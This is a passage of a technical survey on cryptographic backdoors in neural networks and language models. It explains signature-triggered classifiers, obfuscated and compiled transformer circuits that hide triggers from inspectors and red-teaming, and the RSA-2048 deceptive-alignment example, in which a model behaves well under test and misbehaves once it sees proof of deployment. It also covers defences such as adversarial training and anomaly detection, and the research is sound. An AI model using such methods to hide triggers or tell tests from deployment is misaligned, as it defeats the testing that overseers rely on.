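In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) tested the attack on ResNet-18. They hid a message and its signature in the least significant bits of each picture. The message includes the picture's true label. When the signature is valid, the program swaps the network's highest score with the score of a wrong class. The table gives accuracy in percent.

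| Data | Signature scheme | Signature length | Ordinary pictures | Signature in the wrong place | Valid signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ed25519 | 512 bits | 92.26 | 92.29 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet | Ed25519 | 512 bits | 80.11 | 80.11 | 1.03 |
| ImageNet | Dilithium2 | 19,360 bits | 80.11 | 80.11 | 1.03 |

Dilithium2 is meant to resist quantum computers, but its signatures are too long to fit in a CIFAR-10 image, which has only 3,072 values. The swap should make every answer wrong, so the trigger apparently failed on about 1% of images.

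In this implementation, the check runs in software separate from the network, so a customer who received only the network's weights would not receive the backdoor. The attack also works only if the picture reaches that software unprocessed. One wrong bit invalidates a signature, so saving the picture again as a JPEG would normally destroy the trigger.

With Dilithium2, extracting the hidden data took up to 25.8 times as long as ResNet-18 needed to classify the picture. The relative delay was smaller for larger networks, and Ngo and colleagues expect parallel code to reduce it. The program must look for a signature in every picture, so ordinary users would also experience the delay. Black-box undetectability covers only the model's answers, so a tester could notice the delay by timing the model against a clean copy.

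### Watermarks and access control

Ngo and colleagues also propose three legitimate uses for the same mechanism. The first is a watermark for proving ownership, like the one in Case 2. They used a secret key to assign new labels to 100 pictures of handwritten digits. The marked model gave the assigned label every time when the signatures were valid, but without valid signatures it did so for only 14% of the pictures in the CIFAR-10 version and none in the ImageNet version.

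Ngo and colleagues prove that the watermark survives any change to the classifier, but the proof assumes that the checking software stays in place. A thief who copied the whole model could delete that software. The watermark would therefore work only against a thief who did not look for it or could not separate the software from the classifier. They acknowledge that their schemes require outsiders to have only black-box access, and that the watermark does not survive distillation, in which a thief trains a new model on the old one's answers.

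The second use is authentication, where the program gives the network's real answers only to users with a valid key and scrambles them for everyone else. Without the key, accuracy fell to 9.91% on CIFAR-10 and 0.09% on ImageNet, about what random guessing would give. An ordinary login would also keep strangers out of an online service. If the developer distributes the model itself, a user could remove the check.

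The third use is tracing leaks. Each of 100 simulated customers received a copy with its own key and its own labels for the digit pictures. Every copy matched its own labels perfectly and matched any other customer's labels on at most 23% of the pictures.

### A text model and a teaching tool

Two of the four backdoors in van Harskamp's thesis are the random-feature constructions described in Case 1. The other two add a signature check to TinyBERT, a small language model which the thesis uses to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning.

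The simple version uses RSA, a widely used signature scheme. The trigger is a string of 256 letters and digits at the end of the text, and the last character before it determines the answer. The signature check is a clearly separate function in the code. The second version disguises the check as a neural network, using the Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar scheme, which consists mostly of matrix arithmetic. Van Harskamp chose this scheme because nobody had implemented the lattice scheme that Goldwasser and colleagues had suggested. Its trigger is 192 characters long.

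On a small batch of sentence pairs, the clean model took 0.49 seconds, the simple version 0.46 and the disguised version 3.24. The delay would matter less in a larger model. Most of the delay came from a hash function, which condenses a text of any length to 32 bytes before the signature check. Van Harskamp adapted this function from a 2007 design and had to exclude several values that made its output zero. Nobody has shown that the repaired function is secure. If it is not, an outsider might find a second text with the same hash as a signed one and reuse the signature.

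The disguise offers no cryptographic protection either. An inspector would find that TinyBERT has a second network attached, which contains a 65,536-entry multiplication table for an unusual kind of arithmetic. Even a user who never saw the code would notice nearly 200 random characters at the end of a sentence.

*Interactive Simulations of Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bajcsy and Bros, 2024) presents a teaching tool from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that runs in a web browser and trains tiny networks to separate blue points from orange ones. To keep the tool fast, Bajcsy and Bros replaced the signature with a checksum that adds up the character codes of a number's digits and keeps the remainder after division by 256. The checksum has so few possible values that ordinary inputs often match the key by accident. Thirteen unaltered test points changed colour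 when the key was set to 113, so a routine accuracy test could reveal this backdoor.

In a second simulation, Bajcsy and Bros put the checksum inside the network's activation function. Changing one coordinate of a point by less than 0.00000002 turned a confident "blue" into a confident "orange". The backdoor worked when they added the altered function to an already trained network, but not when they trained with the altered function and then moved the weights into clean code. Training was also unstable because the network could not learn the checksum's pattern. The tool's defence compares each point's label with those of nearby training points, which works only if the two colours are well separated.

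### Hiding the check by obfuscation

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Learning and Language Models*, describe a way to hide the check from a tester who has all the weights. The attacker needs only a finished network and does not have to interfere with its training. The procedure has four steps:

1. Convert the network into a Boolean circuit, a set of AND, OR and NOT gates that computes almost the same function on inputs with a fixed number of digits.
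2. Add the backdoor to the circuit.
3. Obfuscate the whole circuit.
4. Convert the result back into a neural network.

The backdoor reads the least significant bits of the input as a password and a signature of the remaining bits. If both are correct, the circuit outputs the attacker's chosen answer. The circuit stores the output of a pseudorandom generator rather than the password itself. A pseudorandom generator is a function that stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random string. To check a password, the circuit stretches it and compares the result with the stored string.

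The proof depends on this detail. The obfuscation guarantee covers only circuits that behave identically, and the clean and backdoored circuits differ when someone enters the password. The proof therefore considers a third circuit, in which the stored string is truly random. If the password has 128 bits and the stored string has 256, there are 2^128 possible passwords and 2^256 possible strings, so the chance that at least one password fits a random string is at most 2^(−128). The third circuit therefore almost certainly has no working password and behaves exactly like the clean one, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. The third circuit is also indistinguishable from the backdoored one, because otherwise someone could tell the generator's output from a random string. The clean and backdoored circuits are therefore indistinguishable after obfuscation.

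This argument does not depend on the signature. Every triggered input contains the password, and the signature prevents anyone who sees one such input from making more.

Under the theorem, the change to each input number can be as small as the attacker likes, but the inputs must have enough spare bits to hold the password and signature. A 128-bit password and a 512-bit signature take up 640 bits, so a loan application with 20 numbers would need 32 spare bits in each. A bank that rounded incomes to whole dollars would erase the trigger. Kalavasis and colleagues acknowledge that adding noise to the inputs would defeat this attack, but they expect modified attacks to get around such defences.

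### Why honest models must be obfuscated too

The proof compares an obfuscated clean circuit with an obfuscated backdoored one. Neither would resemble an ordinary trained network, so Kalavasis and colleagues define undetectability differently from the 2022 paper. Their clean reference distribution consists of honestly trained networks that have gone through the same conversion and obfuscation, without the step that adds the backdoor.

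The two circuits must also be the same size before obfuscation, so an honest vendor would have to pad the clean one with useless gates.

An obfuscated network would be easy to recognize, because its weights would encode logic gates instead of learned features and it would be far larger and slower than an ordinary network with the same accuracy. A vendor might say that the obfuscation protects trade secrets, which is a legitimate reason to use it. But, as with the noise in Case 3, a buyer could refuse all obfuscated models, and would lose nothing by doing so while no honest vendor sells them. The theorem would matter more if obfuscation became practical enough for honest vendors to use routinely, because buyers would then have no efficient way to tell which obfuscated models had backdoors.

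### The cost of obfuscation

Obfuscating a realistically trained neural network is a long way off. According to *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a newsletter from the Zero Knowledge podcast, obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. The figures come from Machina iO, an Ethereum Foundation team that is trying to make obfuscation practical.

The team's code was also incomplete. In *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, Suegami (2025) said that the code encrypted only a fixed key instead of the whole circuit, omitted a step needed for full obfuscation, and used parameters whose security might have been overestimated.

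Estimates for a complete scheme are far worse. In the June 2026 revision of *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) write that obfuscation "remains far from practical". They greatly speed up one step, a former major bottleneck, so that it now accounts for less than 10^(−31) percent of the estimated time to run the obfuscated program. Even if this step took a nanosecond, the full run would take more than 10^24 seconds, over two million times the age of the universe.

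One 2026 goal in PSE's *Machina iO* roadmap is obfuscation for inputs of at least 64 bits, while a CIFAR-10 picture has 24,576 bits. ResNet-18 performs nearly two billion multiplications to classify one ImageNet photograph, and each would need hundreds of gates, so its circuit would have hundreds of billions of gates. Making obfuscation more efficient would not settle whether the conjectures behind it are true, which a later section discusses.

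### Language models

Kalavasis and colleagues extend the construction to language models. The delivered model contains an honest language model and a malicious one, which might carry out unauthorised commands. A password hidden in the prompt switches from the honest model to the malicious one. The attacker combines both models and the password check in one circuit, obfuscates it, and converts it back into a network. An honest vendor would therefore have to pad its circuit by about the size of a second language model.

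Text has no least significant bits in which to hide the password. Kalavasis and colleagues instead assume a steganographic function, which takes a prompt and a string of bits and returns an altered prompt from which a matching function can recover the bits. They suggest using typos but do not construct such a function. A correctly spelled word could stand for 0 and a common misspelling for 1. A 128-bit password would then need a prompt of at least 128 words, with about half of them misspelled. They point out that correcting typos with a second language model would remove the trigger.

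The formal definition requires only that the bits can be recovered, not that the altered prompt keep its meaning or look natural. A function that replaced the entire prompt with words encoding the password would satisfy the definition, so the theorem does not guarantee an inconspicuous trigger. Choosing between synonyms would be less obvious than introducing typos, but short prompts would still have too little room for a long password.

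This version also leaves out the signature. Anyone who obtains one triggered prompt and knows how the password is encoded can extract the password and reuse it in other prompts. Kalavasis and colleagues say that the definition of non-replicability does not carry over directly to language models, and that it is unclear what should replace it.

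## Case 6: cryptographic circuits inside language models

The signature checks in Case 5 were either visible to an inspector or depended on obfuscation that nobody can yet apply to a useful network. The attacker's task is easier if the check does not have to stay hidden. Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024), in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, write cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the architecture of nearly all large language models. The model misbehaves only when its input contains the right secret, and a defender who has every weight still cannot find a working trigger. Draguns and colleagues acknowledge that the backdoor is "not completely undetectable" to someone who reads the weights.

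A transformer splits text into tokens (words or word fragments) and keeps a list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. In every layer, an attention step copies information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called an MLP processes each token's list separately. Both steps add their results to the list. An inserted circuit can work in entries of the list that the original model does not use.

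### How a network computes a lock

A cryptographic lock in a transformer needs four parts:

1. Attention heads collect the characters that might be the secret.
2. MLP layers compute a hash of those characters.
3. A comparison checks the hash against a value stored in the weights.
4. If the two match, a switch adds the attacker's payload to the residual stream.

Jane Street's *can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes a hand-built network, which the trading firm published as a puzzle, that contains the second and third parts. It computes MD5, an older hash function with a 16-byte output, and returns 0 for almost every input. To compare a byte v of the hash with a stored byte x, it calculates

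ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1).

If the stored byte is 90, this gives 0 − 0 + 1 = 1 when v is 90 and 2 − 6 + 4 = 0 when v is 93. The last neuron adds the sixteen results and subtracts 15, so it fires only if every byte matches.

Computing the hash takes far more work. MD5 repeatedly adds 32-bit numbers, and the network has to carry digits from one bit to the next. One adder took about 20 layers, and the whole network has about 2,500 linear layers, while language models usually have a few dozen layers. A longer prompt does not help, because a standard transformer processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. The attacker therefore has to add many layers, make the model generate extra text while it computes, or choose a hash function that needs fewer steps. Some lattice-based hash functions, for example, only multiply the input by a random matrix and keep the remainders.

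The circuit must also be exact, because one wrong bit changes the whole hash. Many language models store numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can represent every whole number up to 256 but rounds 257 to 256. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM2*, compile a small trained network into a larger language model and avoid rounding errors by keeping every sum within this range. Their basic component decides whether a whole number z has reached a threshold θ:

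ReLU(z − θ + 1) − ReLU(z − θ).

The result is 1 if z is at least θ and 0 otherwise. If z is the sum of two bits, a threshold of 2 gives a logical AND and a threshold of 1 gives an OR. Together with a gate that flips a bit, these gates are enough to build any hash function.

### Passwords, signatures and encrypted payloads

The table compares a plain password check with three standard cryptographic locks.

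| Lock | Stored in the weights | Can an inspector find a trigger? | Can an inspector see the payload? | Does one leaked trigger work on other prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain password | The password | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hashed password | Its hash | No | Yes | Yes |
| Password that also decrypts the payload | Its hash and the encrypted payload | No | No | Yes |
| Signature on the prompt | The verification key | No | Yes | No |

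A backdoor is universal if the attacker can use it with any prompt. Draguns and colleagues describe theirs as universal. All four locks can be universal, because the attacker can add the password to any prompt or sign any prompt. But a lock that hashes the entire prompt, rather than just a password inside it, opens for only one exact text.

With a hashed password or a signature, the payload is exposed. An inspector who finds the comparison neuron can set its output to 1 and watch what the model does, without learning the secret. The attacker can prevent this by encrypting the payload with a key derived from the password, so that any other password decrypts it to random numbers.

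Encrypting the payload takes little computation if it is a short text, but a broader change in behaviour needs more data. For example, if the payload pushes a residual stream of 2,560 entries in a chosen direction, with 16 bits for each entry, encrypting it takes 40,960 pseudorandom bits, which requires 160 computations of a 256-bit hash function. A signature cannot serve as the decryption key because it differs for every prompt, but an attacker could require both a password and a signature.

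### What the guarantee covers

The backdoor is unelicitable for any efficient adversary. The reasoning is simplest for a hashed password. The defender can read the stored hash and the whole hash function, but any input that opens the lock must contain a string with that hash. A program that reliably found such inputs could therefore invert the hash function, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. For a signature lock, a program that found such inputs could forge signatures.

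This also explains why automated trigger searches fail. They usually change an input step by step, keeping the changes that bring the model closer to misbehaving. But the hash of a nearly correct password looks unrelated to the stored value, and the comparison still returns 0, so the search gets no sign of progress. Draguns and colleagues say the backdoor defeats both red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and certain formal verification methods.

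Jane Street's puzzle shows how far an inspector can get. A student named Alex saw immediately that all the weights were whole numbers and concluded that someone had designed the network by hand. Alex simplified it from about two million nodes to 75,000 and gave the problem to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The solver reduced the problem to 20,000 variables but got no further. The repeating widths of the layers suggested a hash function, and Alex identified it as MD5 by comparing the network's internal values with the outputs of several common hash functions.

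Even then, Alex could not calculate the input from the stored hash. Guessing worked because the puzzle's designers had deliberately chosen two English words separated by a space. A list of 10,000 common words, which gives 100 million pairs, was too short, but a longer list worked. A random 128-bit password would be one of about 3 × 10^38 possibilities. The guarantee therefore holds only if the attacker chooses an unpredictable secret.

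It also requires the circuit to compute the hash function correctly. Alex found that the network gave wrong hashes for inputs longer than 32 characters, an error its designers had not known about. Alex spent two days tracing the error and found no shortcut to the answer, but a different mistake might make a lock easy to open.

The proof does not rule out a defender noticing the circuit and then rejecting the model or trying to delete the circuit. However, Draguns and colleagues report that their backdoors resist existing mitigation methods, a claim that a later section examines. They also say that their universal backdoors can be harder to detect than some existing designs, which is a much weaker property than white-box undetectability.

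### Compiled circuits in larger models

There appears to be no published follow-up that puts a cryptographic backdoor into a larger language model, but in 2026 several people compiled complicated programs into such models for harmless purposes. Chawla and Dhiman added a story generator to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model from Alibaba, by placing 40 compiled layers in front of its original 24. On ordinary text, every part of the circuit outputs exactly zero, so the original model's calculations stay the same apart from rounding. In the story-writing runs they tested, the circuit produced the same characters as a separate exact version.

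A backdoor could probably affect ordinary performance almost as little, because a failed comparison also outputs zero. But it would have to examine ordinary text, whereas the story generator responds only to 8,192 new tokens Chawla and Dhiman added to the vocabulary. Transformers also rescale the residual stream according to its overall size, so the backdoor circuit would have to erase its intermediate results before they disturbed the original layers.

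The file's size is harder to hide. The combined model takes up 18.1 gigabytes, while 0.8 billion weights at 16 bits each need only about 1.6 gigabytes. The circuit needs a wider residual stream, so Chawla and Dhiman enlarged the original model's matrices and filled the new space with zeros. The story generator has only 5.7 million nonzero weights. A cryptographic lock might be smaller or larger, but anyone who knew the original model's size could check for added layers or a wider residual stream.

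Another project, QwenPU, runs ordinary C programs on a processor compiled into Qwen3.5-4B. In principle, an attacker could use such a processor to run an existing signature checker without designing a special circuit, but it would be very slow. QwenPU needs about 53,000 Qwen3.5-4B tokens to produce one token from a tiny story model with 260,000 weights.

This work no longer requires much specialist skill. Willison (2026) describes how Drew Breunig compiled the processor of a Nintendo games console into Qwen3.5-4B by giving Claude Opus 5.5 short instructions. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) tests whether language models can follow a plain-language instruction to write a backdoor into another model's weights without running or training that model.

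### Why compiled weights stand out

Tracr, a widely used research compiler, translates short programs into transformer weights. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) explains that most of the resulting weights and activations are zero, and that the model uses only a small part of its internal space. The model also stores each program variable in its own place, whereas trained networks seem to store many features in overlapping directions. The *Tracr* paper (2023) lists limited realism among the compiler's weaknesses and describes some of its limitations as fundamental to compiled models.

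This regularity allows software to recover the original program. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to translate compiled weights back into code. It reproduced the program exactly in over 30% of cases, and over 70% of its outputs behaved the same way as the original. A decompiler for cryptographic circuits would have to learn the patterns that a different compiler produces. If it succeeded, it could reveal the hash function and the stored hash, but not the password.

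Nobody appears to have published a test of interpretability tools against the cryptographic circuits of Draguns and colleagues. Many of these tools change a network's internal activations and measure the effect on its output. They would probably miss a dormant lock, because disabling it changes nothing on any input the defender has. Tools that read the weights directly seem more promising. According to Willison, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Rikiya Takehi and others, 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra can interpret and modify a model's weights given as text. Willison got Qwen 3.8 27B to interpret weights on a laptop, using one of the study's examples.

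### What a disguise would take

An attacker could remove the obvious zeros by rotating the coordinates of the residual stream and adjusting every matrix to compensate. The network would compute the same function, but its weights would no longer be mostly zeros or whole numbers. This would introduce rounding errors, so the circuit would have to keep restoring its bits to exactly 0 or 1. An inspector could still search for a rotation that brings the zeros back, and the attacker's rotation would not remove the extra layers.

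Gupta and colleagues use retraining to make compiled circuits look more natural. They train a new network to match the compiled one's outputs, then repeatedly replace some of its internal activations with those from a different input. The same replacement in the compiled network should change its output in the same way. Replacing activations in parts that the circuit does not use should not affect the output. The retrained weights are distributed much more like those of an ordinary network. The method produced 86 such networks, but all perform small tasks.

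This method often fails even at that scale. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied it to 30 candidate programs. For 21 of them, the retrained network did not reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs, and another took too long to compile, leaving eight. A hash function would be much harder, because it involves many more steps and tolerates no errors. Matching the overall distribution of weights would not make the circuit undetectable, since a tester could look for other patterns.

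### Training the circuit instead of compiling it

In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) trained an existing language model, GPT-2-large, to imitate the internal steps of three compiled algorithms. On familiar kinds of input, it reached 99.9% accuracy at checking whether brackets balance, 99.2% at counting letters and 95.0% at adding numbers. When inputs were three times as long, it scored 98.5% on brackets but 2.8% on counting. It scored 0.9% on four-digit sums.

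Small error rates in individual steps would make a hash unreliable. SHA-256, a common hash function, performs 600 additions of 32-bit numbers for a short input. If each addition were right 95% of the time and errors were independent, the chance of a correct hash would be about 4 in 100 trillion. With 99.9% accuracy per addition, the chance would be about 55%.

Training can sometimes get closer to exact computation. dimitrisp's *Can You Train a Computer?* describes a transformer that learned to carry out one step of a very simple computer. When run repeatedly, it executes programs that were not in its training data with over 99.5% accuracy.

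Kaneko tested a harder case, in which the attacker provides only examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers. Each example was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. The secret rule was to multiply each number by a secret weight, add the products, and check whether the remainder after dividing by 1,024 was at least 512. Kaneko fine-tuned four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on up to 10,000 triggers.

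When only one position mattered, the models identified new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy. When all 16 weights were random, their accuracy was 50% or 51%, about chance. They classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. The failure reflects how badly gradient descent learns rules of this kind from labels alone, since 16 weights are too few for cryptographic security. An attacker who has already designed the circuit could also train the model on the correct result of every intermediate step, an approach that neither Kaneko's proof nor this experiment covers.

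## Case 7: an AI that waits for the factors of RSA-2048

In the first six cases, a person plants the backdoor and holds its key. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a hypothetical case in which a model instead acquires something like a backdoor during training, and nobody has yet found the trigger. He meant it as a contrived example of why behavioural tests alone cannot guarantee that a model is safe.

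The example illustrates deceptive alignment, which some researchers call scheming. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for the possibility that an advanced AI system learns to cooperate when subtle cues suggest it is in training, and stops cooperating when those cues are missing. Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* explains that this might begin when a model learns what its trainers reward while having a different objective of its own. Behaving well during training would protect that objective, because gradient descent would have no bad behaviour to correct.

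### The argument

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a list of challenges that RSA Security set for codebreakers. It is the product of two prime numbers that nobody has published. The 2,048 in its name is its length in bits, a common length for encryption keys.

Christiano's example is an objection to relying on adversarial training. In this method, trainers build a second model, the adversary, to search for inputs on which the first model behaves unacceptably, and they penalise the first model for each one. If the adversary found every such input, the trained model would behave acceptably on all inputs. But suppose the model picks a cryptographic puzzle, such as factoring RSA-2048, and behaves badly only when its input contains the solution. The argument then has four steps:

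1. The solution is easy to check, because the model only has to multiply two numbers and compare the result with RSA-2048.
2. The solution is extremely hard to find.
3. Testers therefore cannot produce an input that makes the model misbehave, even if they understand exactly how it works.
4. Someone may eventually publish the solution, and the deployed model may then read it.

Such a model would pass every behavioural test and could still misbehave years later. The backdoor is unelicitable, in the sense used for Case 6, even when it is plainly visible.

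*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two 135-digit factors of a smaller number from the same list, and any computer can confirm them with one multiplication. The last three digits can be checked by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 = 449,391, which ends in the same three digits as RSA-896.

The second step differs from the hardness assumptions in the earlier cases, which concern families of problems whose size grows without limit. RSA-2048 is a single number, and a very short program could print its factors; the only difficulty is that nobody knows what to put in the program. The third step therefore depends on what the testers know at the time.

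The fourth step limits which puzzles would work. If the puzzle is too easy, testers can solve it, and if it is so hard that nobody ever solves it, the model never misbehaves.

### Why testers cannot fake the evidence

A deceptively aligned model has to distinguish real use from a test, and testers can fake most signs of real use, including customers, dates and whole websites. However, they cannot supply the prime factors of RSA-2048 until someone has factored the number, so a model that receives those factors can rule out any test conducted before then.

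The model can infer very little from the absence of the factors, so it would also have to behave well in deployment until they appeared. Their presence shows only that somebody has factored RSA-2048. Testers who factored it privately, or who read the published factors, could include them in a test.

Hubinger extends the example to any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy, and contrasts it with a model that misbehaves at random. Ordinary testing works reasonably well against random misbehaviour. Suppose the model has the same chance of misbehaving each time, and every value of that chance seemed equally likely before testing. After m tests without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in the next n uses is

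n / (m + n + 1).

A million successful tests would reduce the risk over the next 10,000 uses to about 1%. This estimate holds only if the tests resemble real use in every way that affects the model's behaviour. If the factors of RSA-2048 trigger different behaviour in the model, a million tests without them provide no information about that behaviour.

### Describing an input instead of producing it

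Christiano's own answer was to make the adversary's task easier. The adversary only has to describe an input that would make the model misbehave, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", rather than produce one. Christiano calls such a description a pseudo-input. An overseer then judges how the model would behave on an input that fits the description.

The descriptions need limits. No model could be safe on "inputs that would make this model want to kill everyone", because the description itself assumes the bad behaviour. Christiano therefore proposed that a good model should be able to behave acceptably on every permitted description without much difficulty, and that whenever a model is bad, the adversary should be able to find a description that exposes it.

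Hubinger's version, relaxed adversarial training, replaces the fixed limits with probabilities. The overseer estimates how likely deployment is to produce an input that fits the description, and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably on such an input. The penalty is the product of the two. If the overseer gave the model a 20% chance of encountering the factors and a 90% chance of then misbehaving, the penalty would be 0.18. An absurd description would add almost no penalty, because it would almost never fit a real input.

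The overseer in this scheme is a stronger version of the model, such as a person who can consult the model while answering. The overseer cannot run the model on the factors, so it has to predict the model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Hubinger concludes that the approach has little chance without good tools for examining them. Detecting a bad model may be easier than finding a capable model whose good behaviour the overseer can confirm, since the overseer can withhold approval from anything it does not understand.

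If the rule is visible, the overseer's task is simple. The research notes *low vs high stakes alignment* describe a model with an explicit instruction to kill all humans if it receives the solution to a certain logic puzzle. Trainers can object to that instruction without being able to solve the puzzle.

A described condition might also be impossible to satisfy. Mathematicians know that RSA-2048 has factors, but nobody has proved that any text hashes to all zeros under SHA-512, a standard hash function with a 512-bit output. Such a text almost certainly exists, but an adversary who needed a proof that the model could misbehave would not have one. Hubinger's probabilities avoid the need for a proof. Finding such a text by guessing would take around 2^512 attempts, so the chance of one appearing in deployment is practically zero, and so is the danger from that rule. Trainers might still reject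 the model, since whatever produced that rule could have produced others.

### Editing the circuit

An inspector who finds the check could change the model instead of the input, forcing the comparison to return a match, as in Case 6, and observing how the model behaves. Trainers could also include this test in training by penalising any model that becomes harmful after a small edit.

This method could produce false alarms, because a useful model may need to predict what a hostile opponent would do, and a small edit might connect those predictions to the model's own actions. The method also assumes that harmful models are closer to open misbehaviour than safe ones are, which is plausible but unproved.

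Obfuscation could defeat the method, because if the rule were spread through the network in a sufficiently complicated way, there might be no small edit that simulates seeing the factors. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation of the kind described in Case 5. They find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in the informal sense that it is very hard to understand.

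A human attacker could also encrypt the harmful instructions, using RSA-2048 as part of a public key. Anyone can encrypt a message with such a key, but decrypting it is thought to require the factors, so the attacker could store the instructions without being able to read them back. As with the encrypted payloads in Case 6, forcing a match would then reveal nothing useful, but here even the attacker does not need to know the factors. Decryption would take roughly 3,000 multiplications of 2,048-bit numbers, so the network would need either far more computation than for the check alone or an outside program to do it.

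### Detecting the trigger when it arrives

A defender who cannot find the trigger in advance might still recognise it when it arrives. Christiano and colleagues study this task as a game between an attacker and a defender. The players use functions that answer 0 or 1, all from some agreed class:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function f.
2. Chance selects a trigger x* from that distribution.
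3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that gives a different answer from f on x*, but differs from f on at most a small fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender sees the whole function, as in a white-box test, and also the suspicious input. In the comparison with deceptive alignment, f is a fully cooperative model, f* is a deceptively aligned one, and the distribution is the training data. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024) treats the attacker as a worst-case assumption about what training might produce.

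The trigger must be random. If the attacker could choose it, the original and backdoored functions could be interchangeable, and the defender could not tell which was which. The attacker must also choose f before learning the trigger. Otherwise, the attacker could choose an f that already had an exception at x* and produce f* by removing it.

**Unlimited computing power.** The outcome depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The usual measure is its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible combination of answers. Rules of the form "answer 1 if the number exceeds t" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule can give 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best possible chance of winning is

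max(½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender can therefore win almost every time exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/VC.

The defender wins by learning a fresh copy of the function and comparing answers. The defender labels about 1/(5ε) random inputs using the suspect function, predicts the answer on the suspicious input from those examples alone, and repeats this with new examples. If most predictions disagree with the suspect function, the defender raises an alarm. With ε at one in a million, each prediction uses about 200,000 examples, and the chance that any of them falls on an altered input is at most about one in five. For a class with a VC dimension of 1,000, the defender would be wrong at most about 1.5% of the time. However, the prediction method in the proof takes exponential time.

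**Limited computing power.** If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class from examples, this defence is efficient too. Christiano and colleagues also show that defending can be easier than learning. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all polynomial-size circuits.

The proof uses a pseudorandom function, whose answers look like coin tosses to anyone without its secret key. The attacker "punctures" the key, altering it so that it still gives the right answer everywhere except x* and reveals nothing about the answer there. The backdoored circuit contains the punctured key and a stored wrong answer for x*. Obfuscation hides the stored exception. The defender can see the circuit's answer on x* but can't tell whether it is wrong, because the right answer would also look like a coin toss. Someone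 with the original key could calculate the right answer and detect the backdoor.

Decision trees are much easier to defend. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches an endpoint, called a leaf, that gives the answer. If the inputs are uniformly random strings of bits, a leaf 20 tests deep receives about one input in a million. An attacker who may alter only a few inputs must use very deep leaves. A tree with 1,000 leaves sends at most about 0.1% of random inputs to depth 20 or deeper, so the defender can flag any input that goes unusually deep. This check takes no longer than running the tree once.

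Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if, like this one, it examines how the function reached its answer. A mechanistic defence might suit the RSA-2048 case, because the comparison with RSA-2048 would succeed for the first time when the factors arrived. Other mechanisms might show no such change. Thomas Read found a logical formula that differs from a harmless one on a single input, although each of its gates receives each possible combination of values on at least one-eighth of random inputs. Monitoring the gates for rare combinations would miss the backdoor, but simplifying the formula would expose it.

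### Where the comparison with deceptive alignment breaks down

Ordinary text practically never contains the factors of RSA-2048, so ε would be close to zero and the unlimited defender's conditions would be easy to satisfy. But the game requires the trigger to be a random sample from the training data, and the factors are not. Christiano and colleagues identify this as the flaw in the analogy. Under deceptive alignment, the trigger arises from the architecture and the training data, and need not be random.

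The flaw matters most for defences that learn a fresh copy. If ordinary training tends to produce models that wait for evidence of deployment, copies trained in a similar way might do the same, and their answers would match the suspect model's.

The comparison is also too pessimistic in one respect. An attacker delivers only a finished function, but a developer has the training data and can save the model at many stages of training. Hilton suggests using these to look for the point at which the backdoor appears. This information might play the same role as the original key in the pseudorandom example, although nobody has shown that it does.

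A defender who knew that the puzzle was RSA-2048 could use a much simpler monitor that tests whether any long number in the input divides RSA-2048. The monitor would also have to recognise the factors in other formats, such as spelled out in words or contained in a key file. Knowing which puzzle to look for is harder, because a model could use any of countless others.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues did this work, hopes to find methods that work without knowing the puzzle. One is mechanistic anomaly detection, which checks whether a model's output looks good for the usual reasons. ARC also plans to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train the model until that estimate is acceptably small. The estimate would have to cover events too rare to appear in any set of tests.

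### How a model could check the factors

Each prime factor of RSA-2048 has about 309 digits. A language model could multiply them within a single forward pass (one run through its layers), in written reasoning, or by running a program.

A person could design a network to check two candidate factors in one pass. For each of about 230 small primes, the network would calculate the factors' remainders, multiply them, and compare the result with the remainder of RSA-2048. If every comparison matched, the product of the factors would have to equal RSA-2048, because two different numbers of that size cannot have the same remainders for all of those primes. The comparisons can run in parallel, so the network would need width more than depth.

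A network is much less likely to learn an exact check by itself. In Case 6, a model trained to add numbers failed on sums longer than those in its training data, and training on ordinary text doesn't reward multiplying 309-digit numbers without writing out the steps.

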